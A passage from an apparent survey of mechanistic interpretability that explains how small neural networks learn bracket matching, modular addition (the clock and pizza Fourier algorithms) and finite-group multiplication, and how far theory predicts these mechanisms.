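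He also reports a shared core in six pretrained language models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single direction in their later layers controls whether a verb is singular or plural, and reversing it makes the models choose the wrong form. Agreement between a subject and a distant verb resembles bracket matching, but finding a direction that encodes the subject's number doesn't explain how the earlier layers identified the subject.

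Schiffman didn't test bracket languages. A core for Dyck strings would presumably need to contain the type of the last unclosed bracket, since no network can predict the next closing bracket without it. Both the lookup and the cancellation algorithm provide that information, so finding it wouldn't distinguish them. A feature common to all of Li and colleagues' 270 networks also couldn't show which rule a given network follows, because the networks followed different rules.

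### What a theory could predict about bracket networks

The attention in Wen and colleagues' networks differed between seeds, so no theory could have predicted a single algorithm for them from the architecture and the Dyck data alone. It would also have needed the starting weights and the order of the data. Outcomes were more uniform in parts of the two-rule experiment, where all the one-layer networks with weight decay learned to count and all the two-layer networks with the strongest weight decay leaned towards nesting. A theory might have predicted those results, but counting and nesting are rules for accepting strings, and a network can follow either rule by more than one mechanism.

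The absence of nesting checks in one-layer networks seems the easiest of these results to derive. Checking nesting appears to take two stages, finding the depth at every position and then checking whether any depth is negative, and a single layer has only one round of attention. Li and colleagues suggest something similar, but only after seeing the results.

For the three-layer networks, a prediction could at best give the probability of each rule, given the depth and weight decay. Li and colleagues measured how often each outcome occurred but did not derive the frequencies. Deriving them would require a theory of which solution gradient descent reaches when several have equal loss.

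Theorists have derived constraints that every solution must satisfy, and the balance condition is the clearest example. A researcher can test whether it holds for a particular network, where it could prove false, by inserting a matched pair of brackets and measuring what effect remains. The condition also correctly implied that attention patterns need not resemble a stack. But it assumes an idealized first layer and perfect prediction at every length, and Wen and colleagues' ordinary networks, which were accurate on strings of the training length, did not come close to satisfying it.

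## Deriving the Fourier solution to modular addition

Networks trained on modular addition resemble one another much more than the bracket networks do. Small networks with different seeds repeatedly learn solutions built from sines and cosines, which gives theorists a consistent result to derive. Researchers first found this solution by reverse engineering trained networks, and theorists had begun to derive it within a year.

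### The algorithm in a trained transformer

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network fitted those pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data. It kept failing on the other pairs until around pass 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

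The network had learned to treat addition as rotation. If the numbers from 0 to p − 1 sit at equal intervals around a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a sum that goes past p starts again from 0 automatically. The numbers can also go around the circle several times. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The embedding turns each number into the cosine and sine of its angle, at a few frequencies.
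2. Attention and the MLP multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. They rely on identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. The output weights compare that angle with the angle of every possible answer c and add up the results.

The score for each answer is therefore

score(c) = Σ α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where the sum runs over the chosen frequencies and α_k is the weight on each. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

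With p = 5 there are only two distinct frequencies, because k and p − k give the same cosines. For 3 + 4, with both weights set to 1, the scores are:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The correct answer, 2, would score highest with either frequency alone, but only by 0.69. With both, the margin is 2.5. Extra frequencies matter more when p is large. At p = 113, frequency 14 gives a score of 0.998 to an answer that is off by 8, almost the same as the correct answer's score. Frequency 35 gives that wrong answer a score of −0.990, so using both frequencies clearly separates it from the correct one.

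Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on five of the 56 distinct frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The formula with these five explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any of the five raised the loss, while removing everything else from the scores lowered it by 70%. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP, 433 closely followed simple combinations of sines and cosines at a single frequency.

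### What they learned only afterwards

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm after noticing that the network's activations were surprisingly periodic, and had predicted none of this beforehand. They then examined four more networks that differed only in their random seed. All four used the same algorithm but with different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used only 40, 44 and 53. After one run, a researcher could have predicted the algorithm the next network would learn, but not how many frequencies it would use or which ones.

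The timing of grokking also varied with the seed, and Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict it. But they found measures that change gradually before accuracy jumps. One of these, restricted loss, is the network's loss when its scores contain only the key frequencies. It starts to fall thousands of passes before accuracy on unseen pairs rises, so the mechanism forms gradually. However, to compute restricted loss at pass 5,000, a researcher needs to know which frequencies the network will use at the end. A variant of another measure avoids this by trying all 56 frequencies, though it still assumes that the network will learn a Fourier algorithm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, reports that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

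### Clocks and pizzas

A modest change to the architecture can produce a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59. One was an ordinary one-layer transformer. The other was the same except that its attention was constant, so its heads could only add up the positions with equal weight.

Both networks arranged the numbers in circles. The ordinary transformer used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. The network with constant attention used a new one, which they call the pizza.

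The pizza algorithm averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 6 and 8 lies in the direction of 7, and the midpoint between 12 and 2 lies in the direction of 1. The numbers 7 and 1 are at opposite ends of a line through the centre, and every pair that sums to 2 modulo 12 has its midpoint on that line. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the sum by finding the line nearest to the midpoint. The points nearest to a given line form two opposite slices of the circle, like those of a pizza.

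For this to work, both ends of a line have to lead to the same answer. A network can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and doubling the angle makes opposite directions coincide. Ordinary MLP neurons can easily compute absolute values. The clock algorithm instead multiplies its inputs, which attention can do because it multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input.

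The pizza algorithm works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is at the centre whatever their sum. On a clock face, 4 and 10 have the same midpoint as 3 and 9, although 4 + 10 is 2 and 3 + 9 is 0 modulo 12. With a prime modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close to it. The trained network reduced this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%.

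At a single frequency, the two algorithms give these scores:

clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to distinguish the algorithms. In the pizza algorithm, the score of the correct answer depends on the difference between a and b. "Distance irrelevance" is near 0 if this difference explains all the variation in correct scores, and near 1 if it explains none. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the ordinary transformer. "Gradient symmetricity" compares how a score responds to small changes in the embedding of a with how it responds to small changes in the embedding of b. Averaging treats the two inputs alike, while multiplication generally doesn't. This measure was 99.4% for the network with constant attention and 33.4% for the ordinary transformer.

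Zhong and colleagues then trained networks between these extremes by blending normal and constant attention in different proportions. As the share of normal attention rose, the networks switched sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks switched at a larger share, and they suggest this is because extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention. The direction of the switch makes sense given what each algorithm requires, but they found where it occurs by fitting a boundary to the trained networks.

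### One family of solutions

The clock and pizza scores differ only by a factor that depends on a − b. This factor is the same for every answer c, so the correct answer still scores highest at that frequency unless the factor is zero. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) later treated both algorithms as natural uses of the fact that the correct sum is the c that maximises cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). Zhong and colleagues also found networks that seemed to be hybrids, possibly using some circles as clocks and others as pizzas.

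On this view, training leads to a family of solutions, and the architecture determines which one a network learns. A theory that derives circles and single-frequency neurons predicts the representation, and it can be correct for both kinds of network. To predict the algorithm, it would also have to specify whether the network multiplies or averages.

Some networks may not belong to the family. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained passed their test for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. But the test is strict, requiring each of the four main directions in the embedding to be almost entirely one frequency, so a network that mixed two frequencies in one direction would fail. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study.

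### Deriving the waves from the margin

A network can add correctly modulo p with many different sets of weights, most of which don't involve sines and cosines. Morwani and colleagues set out to explain why training tends to produce weights that do. Their explanation uses the margin, which for any pair of inputs is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of a wrong one. A network's margin is the smallest margin over all pairs. Doubling every weight would increase the margin without improving the network, so they compare networks whose weights have the same total size.

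The derivation makes four assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron computes (u_a + v_b)², where u_a and v_b are its input weights for the two numbers, and adds this value times its output weights to the scores.
- The training data contain all p² pairs.
- Training finds the lowest possible loss, including a vanishingly small penalty on the size of the weights. An earlier theorem shows that the margin is then as large as possible.
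- The penalty measures size with the L2,3 norm, which adds up the cubes of the neurons' lengths and takes the cube root.

This norm is an unusual choice, but it makes the problem much easier. Doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies both its output and its contribution to the sum of cubes by eight. Replacing one large neuron with several scaled-down copies that produce the same total output therefore leaves the sum unchanged. This let Morwani and colleagues work out which single neurons are best and then combine them into a network.

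"Feature emergence via margin maximization" proves that if the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, then in every solution with the largest margin, each neuron's input and output weights form waves of a single frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. Weights that aren't concentrated on particular frequencies can also classify all the pairs correctly, but with smaller margins.

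In a network trained to add modulo 71 under these conditions, the weights were single-frequency waves and the margin approached the predicted maximum. The weights looked similar in a network that the theorem doesn't cover, with an ordinary penalty and ordinary ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs.

Nanda and colleagues had already observed the single-frequency waves that Morwani and colleagues explained, so this part of the result is a retrodiction. The theorem adds the exact size of the largest margin and the claim that every frequency should appear. That claim doesn't extend to the transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied, which used three to five of their 56 frequencies. A lack of neurons doesn't obviously explain the difference, because the theorem requires 448 neurons at p = 113 and the transformer's MLP had 512. The cause may be the ordinary weight penalty, the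 embedding that both inputs share, or something else that the theorem leaves out.

The theorem also describes only the end of training. It can't predict when a frequency will appear or which neurons will adopt it.

### Learning the strongest frequency first

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, derived the order in which a network learns its frequencies. They considered networks with one hidden layer whose weights start very close to zero and then follow the gradient smoothly. In their account, training alternates between long plateaus and sudden drops in the loss:

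1. At the start, every neuron is dormant, meaning that it is too small to affect the output. The error is therefore the whole target.
2. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction in which its output would correlate best with the error. Kunin and colleagues call this correlation the neuron's utility. The neuron also grows, but while it is small it turns much faster than it grows.
3. When a neuron reaches a certain size it becomes active, and the loss drops.
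4. The active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling, which leaves a smaller error.
5. The remaining dormant neurons turn towards the new error, and the cycle repeats.

The setup for modular addition represents each number by a shifted copy of a fixed template, which is a list of p values. The number 3 is represented by the template shifted by three places, with values that move past the end wrapping around to the beginning. Given the shifted copies for a and b, the network has to output the template shifted by a + b places.

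Any template is a sum of waves, and its Fourier coefficient x̂(k) measures the wave at frequency k. Let û(k), v̂(k) and ŵ(k) be the corresponding coefficients of a neuron's two sets of input weights and its output weights. When the phases of these waves line up, the neuron's utility at the start of training is proportional to

Σ |x̂(k)|³ · |û(k)| · |v̂(k)| · |ŵ(k)|

The product of three weights explains why neurons specialise. Suppose two frequencies are equally strong in the template, and a neuron divides its squared length equally between them. Each of its three factors shrinks by a factor of √2 at both frequencies, so each product falls to about 0.35 of what it would be with a single frequency. The two products add up to only 0.71, so the utility is higher when the neuron uses one frequency. Kunin and colleagues proved that the utility has no local maxima except at the template's strongest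 frequency, so for almost any starting weights a dormant neuron that keeps turning will settle on that frequency. Once the active neurons have learned it, it disappears from the error, and the next strongest frequency takes its place.

They tested this with p = 20 and a template made of three waves, with coefficients of 10 at frequency 1, 5 at frequency 3, and 2.5 at frequency 5. According to the theory, the network should learn the frequencies in that order. The theory also gives the loss on each plateau, which is the sum of |x̂(k)|²/p over the frequencies not yet learned:

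| Frequencies learned | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| None | 6.56 |
| 1 | 1.56 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.31 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0 |

A network of 18 neurons learned the frequencies in the predicted order, and its training closely followed a simulation of the theory from the same starting weights. As predicted, its neurons formed one group per frequency, with varied phases within each group. The theory also gives a minimum waiting time for each new frequency, which is proportional to the inverse cube of the frequency's coefficient, so halving the coefficient makes the minimum eight times as long, other things being equal.

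The waves were again a retrodiction, but the order was a new prediction. The experiment tests this prediction well because the researchers chose the coefficients and could have put them in any other order. The theory and the experiment appeared in the same paper, so the prediction wasn't registered beforehand.

The derivation isn't fully rigorous. Kunin and colleagues proved that their step-by-step process matches smooth gradient descent for a simpler kind of network, in the limit of vanishingly small initial weights, but they didn't prove this for the network that learns modular addition. For modular addition, they also assumed that all the neurons for one frequency become active at once.

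Most experiments on modular addition use one-hot inputs, which represent each number as a list of zeros with a single 1. A template like this contains every frequency at equal strength, so the coefficients can't determine an order.

### How initial weights choose a frequency

With one-hot inputs, the starting weights determine which frequency each neuron learns. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 23, using every pair of inputs and a standard loss and optimiser. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. The phase of each neuron's output weights, which is how far their wave is shifted along the number line, was exactly twice the phase of its input weights. If the input weights followed cos(2πkj/p + φ), where j is the number, the output weights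 followed cos(2πkj/p + 2φ).

The doubled phase is easiest to explain for neurons that square their input, which He and colleagues used in most of their theory. Writing ω for 2πk/p, a neuron adds the waves for a and b:

cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ) = 2 cos(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)

Squaring this produces a wave with the angle ω(a + b) + 2φ. An output phase of 2φ cancels the neuron's own phase and leaves cos(ω(a + b − c)), the term that identifies the correct answer. Squaring also produces unwanted terms that depend on φ, which cancel if the neurons at each frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle. He and colleagues found that the phases were spread almost evenly.

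The result still contains the factor cos²(ω(a − b)/2), which is similar to the factor in the pizza algorithm. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, with both frequencies used equally, the answers 0 to 4 score −0.5, 0.125, 0.75, 0.125 and −0.5. The correct answer, 2, still has the highest score, but 1 and 3 score higher than they should because they are the answers to 3 + 3 and 4 + 4. This fits He and colleagues' description of the learned function as a "flawed indicator function". In the networks that Morwani and colleagues and Kunin and colleagues studied, the two inputs have separate weights and can have different phases. The extra terms can then cancel too, which leaves the clock algorithm's score.

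At the start of training, a neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. How fast each frequency grows depends on its strength and its phase error, which is how far its output phase is from twice its input phase, and a small lead compounds. As He and colleagues proved, the frequency with the largest initial strength and the smallest phase error grows exponentially faster than the others and takes over the neuron. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the outcome depends on the random initial weights.

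Earlier researchers had reported single-frequency neurons and matching phases, so the analysis explains those features after the fact. The rule for the winning frequency is new. It can be applied to a network's starting weights before training, which would help predict previously unexplained differences between seeds.

In a network with 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, this rule predicts which frequency each neuron will adopt, but we already know which frequencies the network will use because all 11 appear. The rule would be more useful for a transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues studied, where only a few frequencies survive, but the proof doesn't cover that case. An informal check on a trained network gives some reason to think something similar happens there. At the start of training, its embedding already looked roughly circular in the directions where it eventually formed a circle.

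He and colleagues also offer an explanation of grokking. Missing pairs in the training data disturb the competition between frequencies, and the network first memorises. Weight decay then removes the leftover noise, and the network generalises in two stages. This explanation is also a retrodiction, and it describes the order of the stages but does not forecast their timing.

### What the derivations leave out

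The derivations depend on several simplifications:

- Quadratic activation: squaring u + v gives the product 2uv directly, so the multiplication that addition of angles requires is already built in. ReLU neurons can only approximate it. He and colleagues extended part of their analysis to ReLU, and their experiments with ReLU neurons showed the same waves and phases.
- Two layers of weights and no attention: changing the attention moved Zhong and colleagues' networks between the clock and the pizza, so these derivations can't predict that switch.
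- Small initial weights: Kunin and colleagues' account needs dormant neurons to leave the error unchanged while they turn, and He and colleagues' proofs also approximate the dynamics for small weights. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that real loss curves don't always have visible steps.
- Complete data: the main results assume training on every pair, so the network never has to choose between memorising and generalising. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied saw fewer than a third of the pairs.

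For full transformers, the evidence comes from experiments. Nanda and colleagues report broadly consistent results across different numbers of layers, shares of the data and prime moduli. Zhong and colleagues found a low share of circular embeddings in their deeper networks, but this does not necessarily contradict those results. The two groups used different criteria, and a network can rely on a few frequencies without passing the test for circles.

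More recently, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, used the known solution to predict part of a new network. They trained a two-layer transformer on problems that combine variables with addition modulo 59, such as finding b + 19 when b = 17. From earlier work on modular addition, they predicted that the input to each MLP neuron would have the form

cos(2πkn/59 + α) + cos(2πkm/59 + β)

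where n and m are the numbers to be added. The trained network matched this almost perfectly. The MLP received nearly the same input whether the problem gave the numbers directly or through variables. When Exoo and colleagues isolated the part of the network that does the addition, it got 99.94% of pairs right.

This predicts the representation by analogy with other trained networks rather than deriving it from the architecture and data. It also doesn't determine which algorithm in the Fourier family the network learned. The prediction concerns the values that enter the neurons, while the factor that distinguishes the clock from the pizza depends on how the phases α and β vary across neurons and on what the neurons do next. Attention in the second layer does little more than add the two numbers' vectors, much as constant attention does, which suggests the pizza algorithm but doesn't establish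 it. The detailed analysis covers a single training run, although Exoo and colleagues expect the same mechanism for other seeds.

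## Two rival accounts of networks that multiply group elements

Modular addition is a simple case of a more general task, in which a network receives two elements of a finite group and must output their product. The complexity limits on composing permutations concern long sequences, so even a small network can compute a single product. In 2023, two teams reverse engineered the same kind of network trained on this task and reported different algorithms.

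### Rearranging three cups

S3, the group of six ways to rearrange three objects, is small enough to work through by hand. With three cups in a row, one can leave them alone, swap any of three pairs, or move every cup one place left or right, with the end cup moving to the other end. In the product xy, y acts first and x second.

A matrix representation ρ assigns a square matrix to every element so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy), which means that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their product. The sign representation assigns the single number −1 to each swap and 1 to the other three rearrangements. Another representation treats the three places as the corners of an equilateral triangle and assigns each rearrangement the 2 × 2 matrix that rotates or reflects the triangle to match. Both are irreducible, meaning they don't split into smaller representations. For addition modulo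 a prime, the irreducible representations are rotations, one for each Fourier frequency, plus a trivial one.

A coset comes from a subgroup, which is a smaller group inside the group. The two rearrangements that leave the cup in place 3 alone form a subgroup. Applying the same rearrangement after each of them gives a left coset, which contains every rearrangement that moves the cup in place 3 to one particular place. Applying it before each of them gives a right coset, which contains every rearrangement that brings the cup from one particular place to place 3. Either way, the six rearrangements fall into three cosets of two.

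### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to multiply elements of S5, the 120 permutations of five objects. They proposed an algorithm that generalises the Fourier solution to modular addition and works for any finite group:

1. Convert the inputs a and b to the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
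3. Give each possible answer c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr ρ(abc⁻¹).

The trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. It is largest for the identity matrix, which appears when c = ab. With the triangle matrices, the correct answer scores 2, three wrong answers score 0 and the other two score −1. With rotation matrices, the score is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), the same wave that networks use for modular addition.

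The main evidence came from one network, which relied on the sign representation and the "standard" representation. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices to represent permutations of five objects, just as the triangle matrices represent permutations of three.

- Scores: the traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. Keeping only that part lowered the loss by 70%.
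- Weights: almost all of the variation in the input weights lay in 17 directions out of a possible 120, and the entries of the sign and standard matrices span exactly those 17.
- Hidden layer: 7 neurons dealt only with the sign and 119 only with the standard representation, while 2 never fired. The researchers could recover the matrix ρ(ab) from the activations.
- Ablation: removing the standard ρ(ab) from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Removing ρ(a) and ρ(b) from the same layer made no difference.

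The second step was the weakest. ReLU neurons don't multiply their inputs. Chughtai and colleagues worked out explicitly how they could, but only for representations made of single numbers. In the standard neurons, ρ(ab) accounted for just 11.3% of the variance.

Chughtai and colleagues also wanted to find out whether networks trained on the same task learn the same thing. They trained ordinary networks and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination, and concluded that all of them used some version of the algorithm. But which representations the networks learned, how many, and in what order varied with the seed. The researchers call this shared family of solutions weak universality, as opposed to strong universality, in which every network would learn the same features.

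The researchers had expected networks to prefer representations with small matrices. Over 50 seeds on S5, the sign representation usually came first, but some networks learned 5 × 5 matrices. S5 also has two representations with 4 × 4 matrices: the standard one and a "sign-standard" one that multiplies each standard matrix by its permutation's sign. Networks learned the standard one much more often, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They suggested that a network's starting weights might be used to predict its features before training.

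### Following one object

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same architecture on S5 and S6, the permutations of six objects. They noticed that one neuron's input from each permutation took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of a 20-element subgroup. S5 has only 156 subgroups, so they could check every one for every neuron. For more than 99% of neurons, sorting the permutations into the cosets of some subgroup removed some of the variation in input, and usually almost all of it.

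The mechanism is easiest to see with the cups. Suppose a neuron checks whether the cup that starts in place 3 ends in place 1 after y and then x. It adds one number for each permutation:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If y moves the cup from place 3 to this place | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| If x moves the cup from this place to place 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The numbers cancel exactly when x picks up the cup from the place where y put it. If they don't cancel, the cup can't end in place 1. A ReLU neuron fires only when the sum is positive, so it misses half of these cases. A second neuron with the signs reversed can detect the rest. When either neuron fires, it raises the scores of answers that put the cup somewhere else. For S5, 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, are enough to identify the product.

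Under this account, reversing the sign of both inputs to the hidden layer should do no harm, since the same pairs still cancel. In tests, accuracy stayed at 100% when both were reversed and fell to zero when only one was. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which makes each neuron fire whenever the sum isn't zero, cut the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, although the networks had never trained with absolute values.

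### Where the accounts disagreed

Both teams found that the weights concentrate on a few irreducible representations, and that removing those parts destroys performance. They also agreed about the sign, where the coset account and the matrix account describe the same computation. For everything else they differed as follows:

| Question | Chughtai and colleagues | Stander and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
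| What do the input weights hold? | The entries of ρ(a) and ρ(b) | A number for each coset |
| What does the hidden layer do? | It multiplies the matrices | It checks which cosets the product can't be in |
| Why do the scores follow the trace? | The network computes the trace | The network counts the cosets that ab and c share |

The last row shows why the scores couldn't distinguish the two accounts. Two permutations share one of the cosets described above for each object they send to the same place. With three cups, the correct answer shares three cosets with ab, three wrong answers share one, and the other two share none. Subtracting 1 from each count gives 2, 0 and −1, which are the scores from the trace formula.

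The evidence inside the network was harder to reconcile. Stander and colleagues couldn't find the matrices in the weights or any sign that the hidden layer multiplied them, and the matrix account doesn't explain why neurons are constant on cosets. Subgroups and representations also don't match one to one. Neurons for one ten-element subgroup behaved identically in different runs but used different representations.

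### Corners that change places

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed, which they describe in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. The matrices of a representation can permute a finite set of vectors, as the triangle matrices permute the triangle's three corners. The researchers call such a set a ρ-set. For the standard representation of S5, it consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

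The network has a neuron, or several that add up to one, for every pair of vectors b and b′ from the set. Together these neurons give an answer z the score

score(z) = −Σ (b · ρ(z)b′) · ReLU[b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′]

where the sum runs over all pairs and a is a fixed direction that the neurons share. In the triangle example, ρ(y) moves the corner b′ to another corner, and a reads off that corner's height. Every permutation that moves b′ to the same corner gives the same number, which is why the neuron is constant on cosets. The number is also a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(y), which is why the neuron uses a single representation. If the triangle is turned so that its corners have heights 1, 0 and −1, the neurons are those that follow a cup from place to place.

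The formula gives the correct product the highest score because the neurons that would lower that score most are the ones whose inputs cancel. With the heights 1, 0 and −1, the nine neurons give the correct answer a score of 2, two wrong answers 0.5 each and the other three −1 each. These scores differ from those of the trace formula, so the network can find the right answer without multiplying the matrices exactly.

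Wu and colleagues also prove that a function on the group has this form whenever it uses a single irreducible representation and is constant on the cosets of some subgroup. So for the inputs to any one neuron, the two earlier observations together are equivalent to the new one. The earlier accounts did not describe how a neuron's input weights relate to its output weights, or how one neuron relates to the next.

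The size of the ρ-set explains why networks learned the standard representation so often. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has 5 vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest one for sign-standard has 10 vectors and needs 100. Ranking the representations of S5 by the size of their smallest ρ-set gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learned them. These sizes can be computed from the group before training, but researchers found out that they mattered only by studying trained networks.

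### Scoring an explanation by what it can prove

Wu and colleagues turned each explanation into a guaranteed lower bound on a network's accuracy. The method, which builds on earlier work on compact proofs, has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. For each input pair, calculate the margin by which the idealised network prefers the correct answer.
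3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than that limit. The real network must get all of them right.

Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would give its exact accuracy, so the proof is only interesting if it takes less work. The ρ-set explanation saves work because, in its formula, changing the inputs only changes which answer receives which score. The margin is therefore the same for every pair, and a single run of the idealised network finds it. The whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair.

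Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for all of them. The ρ-set explanation gave an average bound of 50.4%, with nearly all networks close to either 100% or 0%. The bound was at least 95% for 45 networks. They traced failures to real differences between the networks. In some, the direction a varied between neurons, and in others, some pairs of vectors were missing. Networks of the first kind had higher losses and larger weights, so training may have left them in poor solutions. The 55 networks with neither problem had an average bound of 91.7%.

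A bound of 0% doesn't show that an explanation is false, because the proof has to use the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves open. Neurons in all 100 networks were constant on cosets, but the coset account doesn't specify which number goes with which coset, or what the output weights should be. Wu and colleagues concede that their proof may have been too pessimistic about cosets. They couldn't get a useful bound from the matrix account either, because it doesn't specify how the ReLU neurons multiply.

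They also repeated the earlier causal tests on a network that couldn't have been using the coset algorithm, and the results went in the same direction as before. Passing those tests was therefore weaker evidence for the coset account than it had seemed.

### Which representation comes first

By 2026, theorists were deriving these features from training. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, applied Alternating Gradient Flows, the method that had predicted the order of frequencies in modular addition, to products of k elements from any finite group. The set-up is the same, with each input a rearranged copy of a fixed template, but the neurons now apply a polynomial of degree k. At each stage, the theory predicts that the network will learn whichever remaining representation has the largest value of

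‖x̂(ρ)‖^(k+1) / (C n)^((k−1)/2)

Here ‖x̂(ρ)‖ measures how strongly the template contains ρ, n is the number of rows in ρ's matrices, and C is 1 if ρ equals its complex conjugate and 2 otherwise. When the template contains all representations equally strongly, those with smaller matrices come first, and this preference grows with k. For the three cups, the value for the sign representation is 1.4 times the value for the triangle representation when k is 2, and 4 times when k is 5.

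Trained networks did learn the sign first, and the delay before they learned the triangle representation lengthened as k went from 2 to 5. The researchers also made the initial weights 10,000 times larger over that range, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sequence length. In other experiments they set the strength of each representation, and networks learned the representations one at a time in the predicted order. But the researchers usually made the small representations much stronger, because this produced clearer steps.

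Marchetti and colleagues regard their result as a form of the strong universality that the 2023 study didn't find, and argue that the preference is too slight to notice easily when k is 2. But their result doesn't explain why trained ReLU networks in the earlier data clearly favoured one of the standard and sign-standard representations of S5, since the formula gives both the same value with ordinary one-hot inputs.

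The theory also shows what long products cost a shallow network. When k is 2, a network of squaring neurons can multiply two numbers with the identity

z₁z₂ = ¼[(z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)²]

The second square cancels the unwanted terms of the first. With k factors, the number of sign combinations needed for this cancellation grows like 2ᵏ. For addition modulo 11, Marchetti and colleagues' formula gives a required width of 30 neurons for two numbers and 1,120 for six. In 2,205 training runs on cyclic groups, the required width grew roughly in line with the formula.

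Deep or recurrent networks avoid the exponential growth in size because they can multiply two elements at a time. A recurrent network can multiply k elements in k − 1 steps, and a deep network can combine neighbouring pairs in about log₂ k layers, as in the associative algorithm for permutations. The number of neurons needed for each product depends only on the group. These results show that efficient weights exist, but not whether training finds them. There is partial evidence that it does in recurrent networks, which learned representations one at a time and mostly kept them separate from one step to the next.

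### One direction per neuron

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves more about individual neurons, for products of two elements. The network has one hidden layer of squaring neurons and trains on every pair. Training first changes only the direction of each neuron's weights, keeping their overall size fixed and small, and then changes only the size. While the scores are small, the researchers can replace the usual loss with a simpler one. They prove that the two losses lead to nearly the same weights over any fixed period if the initial scale is small enough.

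Under the simpler loss, they prove that the following happens to every neuron with probability one over the random starting weights:

- Its two sets of input weights and its output weights all settle on the same irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate.
- Within that representation, each set of weights has a coefficient matrix of rank one, meaning a single column multiplied by a single row. The output matrix is a positive multiple of the second input's matrix times the first's.

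In one test, 1,024 neurons learned to add pairs of numbers, with the first entries added modulo 3 and the second entries modulo 5. Each neuron learned one frequency, and its output phase was the sum of its input phases, as the theorem implies. This test can't check the claim about rank, because every irreducible representation of that group maps each element to a single number.

But Wu and colleagues had already measured the coefficient matrices in networks trained on S5 and found that they were close to rank one and followed the same product rule. The theorem therefore accounts for those findings after the fact, and it assumes squaring neurons instead of the ReLU neurons in the trained networks.

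### Would a theory have settled the dispute sooner?

Morwani and colleagues' 2023 work on margins offered a partial theory. It also covered general groups and, according to Wu and colleagues, showed that the best solution for squaring neurons must match Chughtai and colleagues' observation that each neuron uses a single representation. This couldn't settle the dispute, because both sides accepted that observation but disagreed about what ReLU neurons do with the representation.

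The theory of sequential composition might even have supported the wrong account. The neurons it models can multiply exactly, and with one-hot inputs its function for each representation is the trace formula. Someone applying the theory to the disputed networks would probably have concluded that they multiply matrices.

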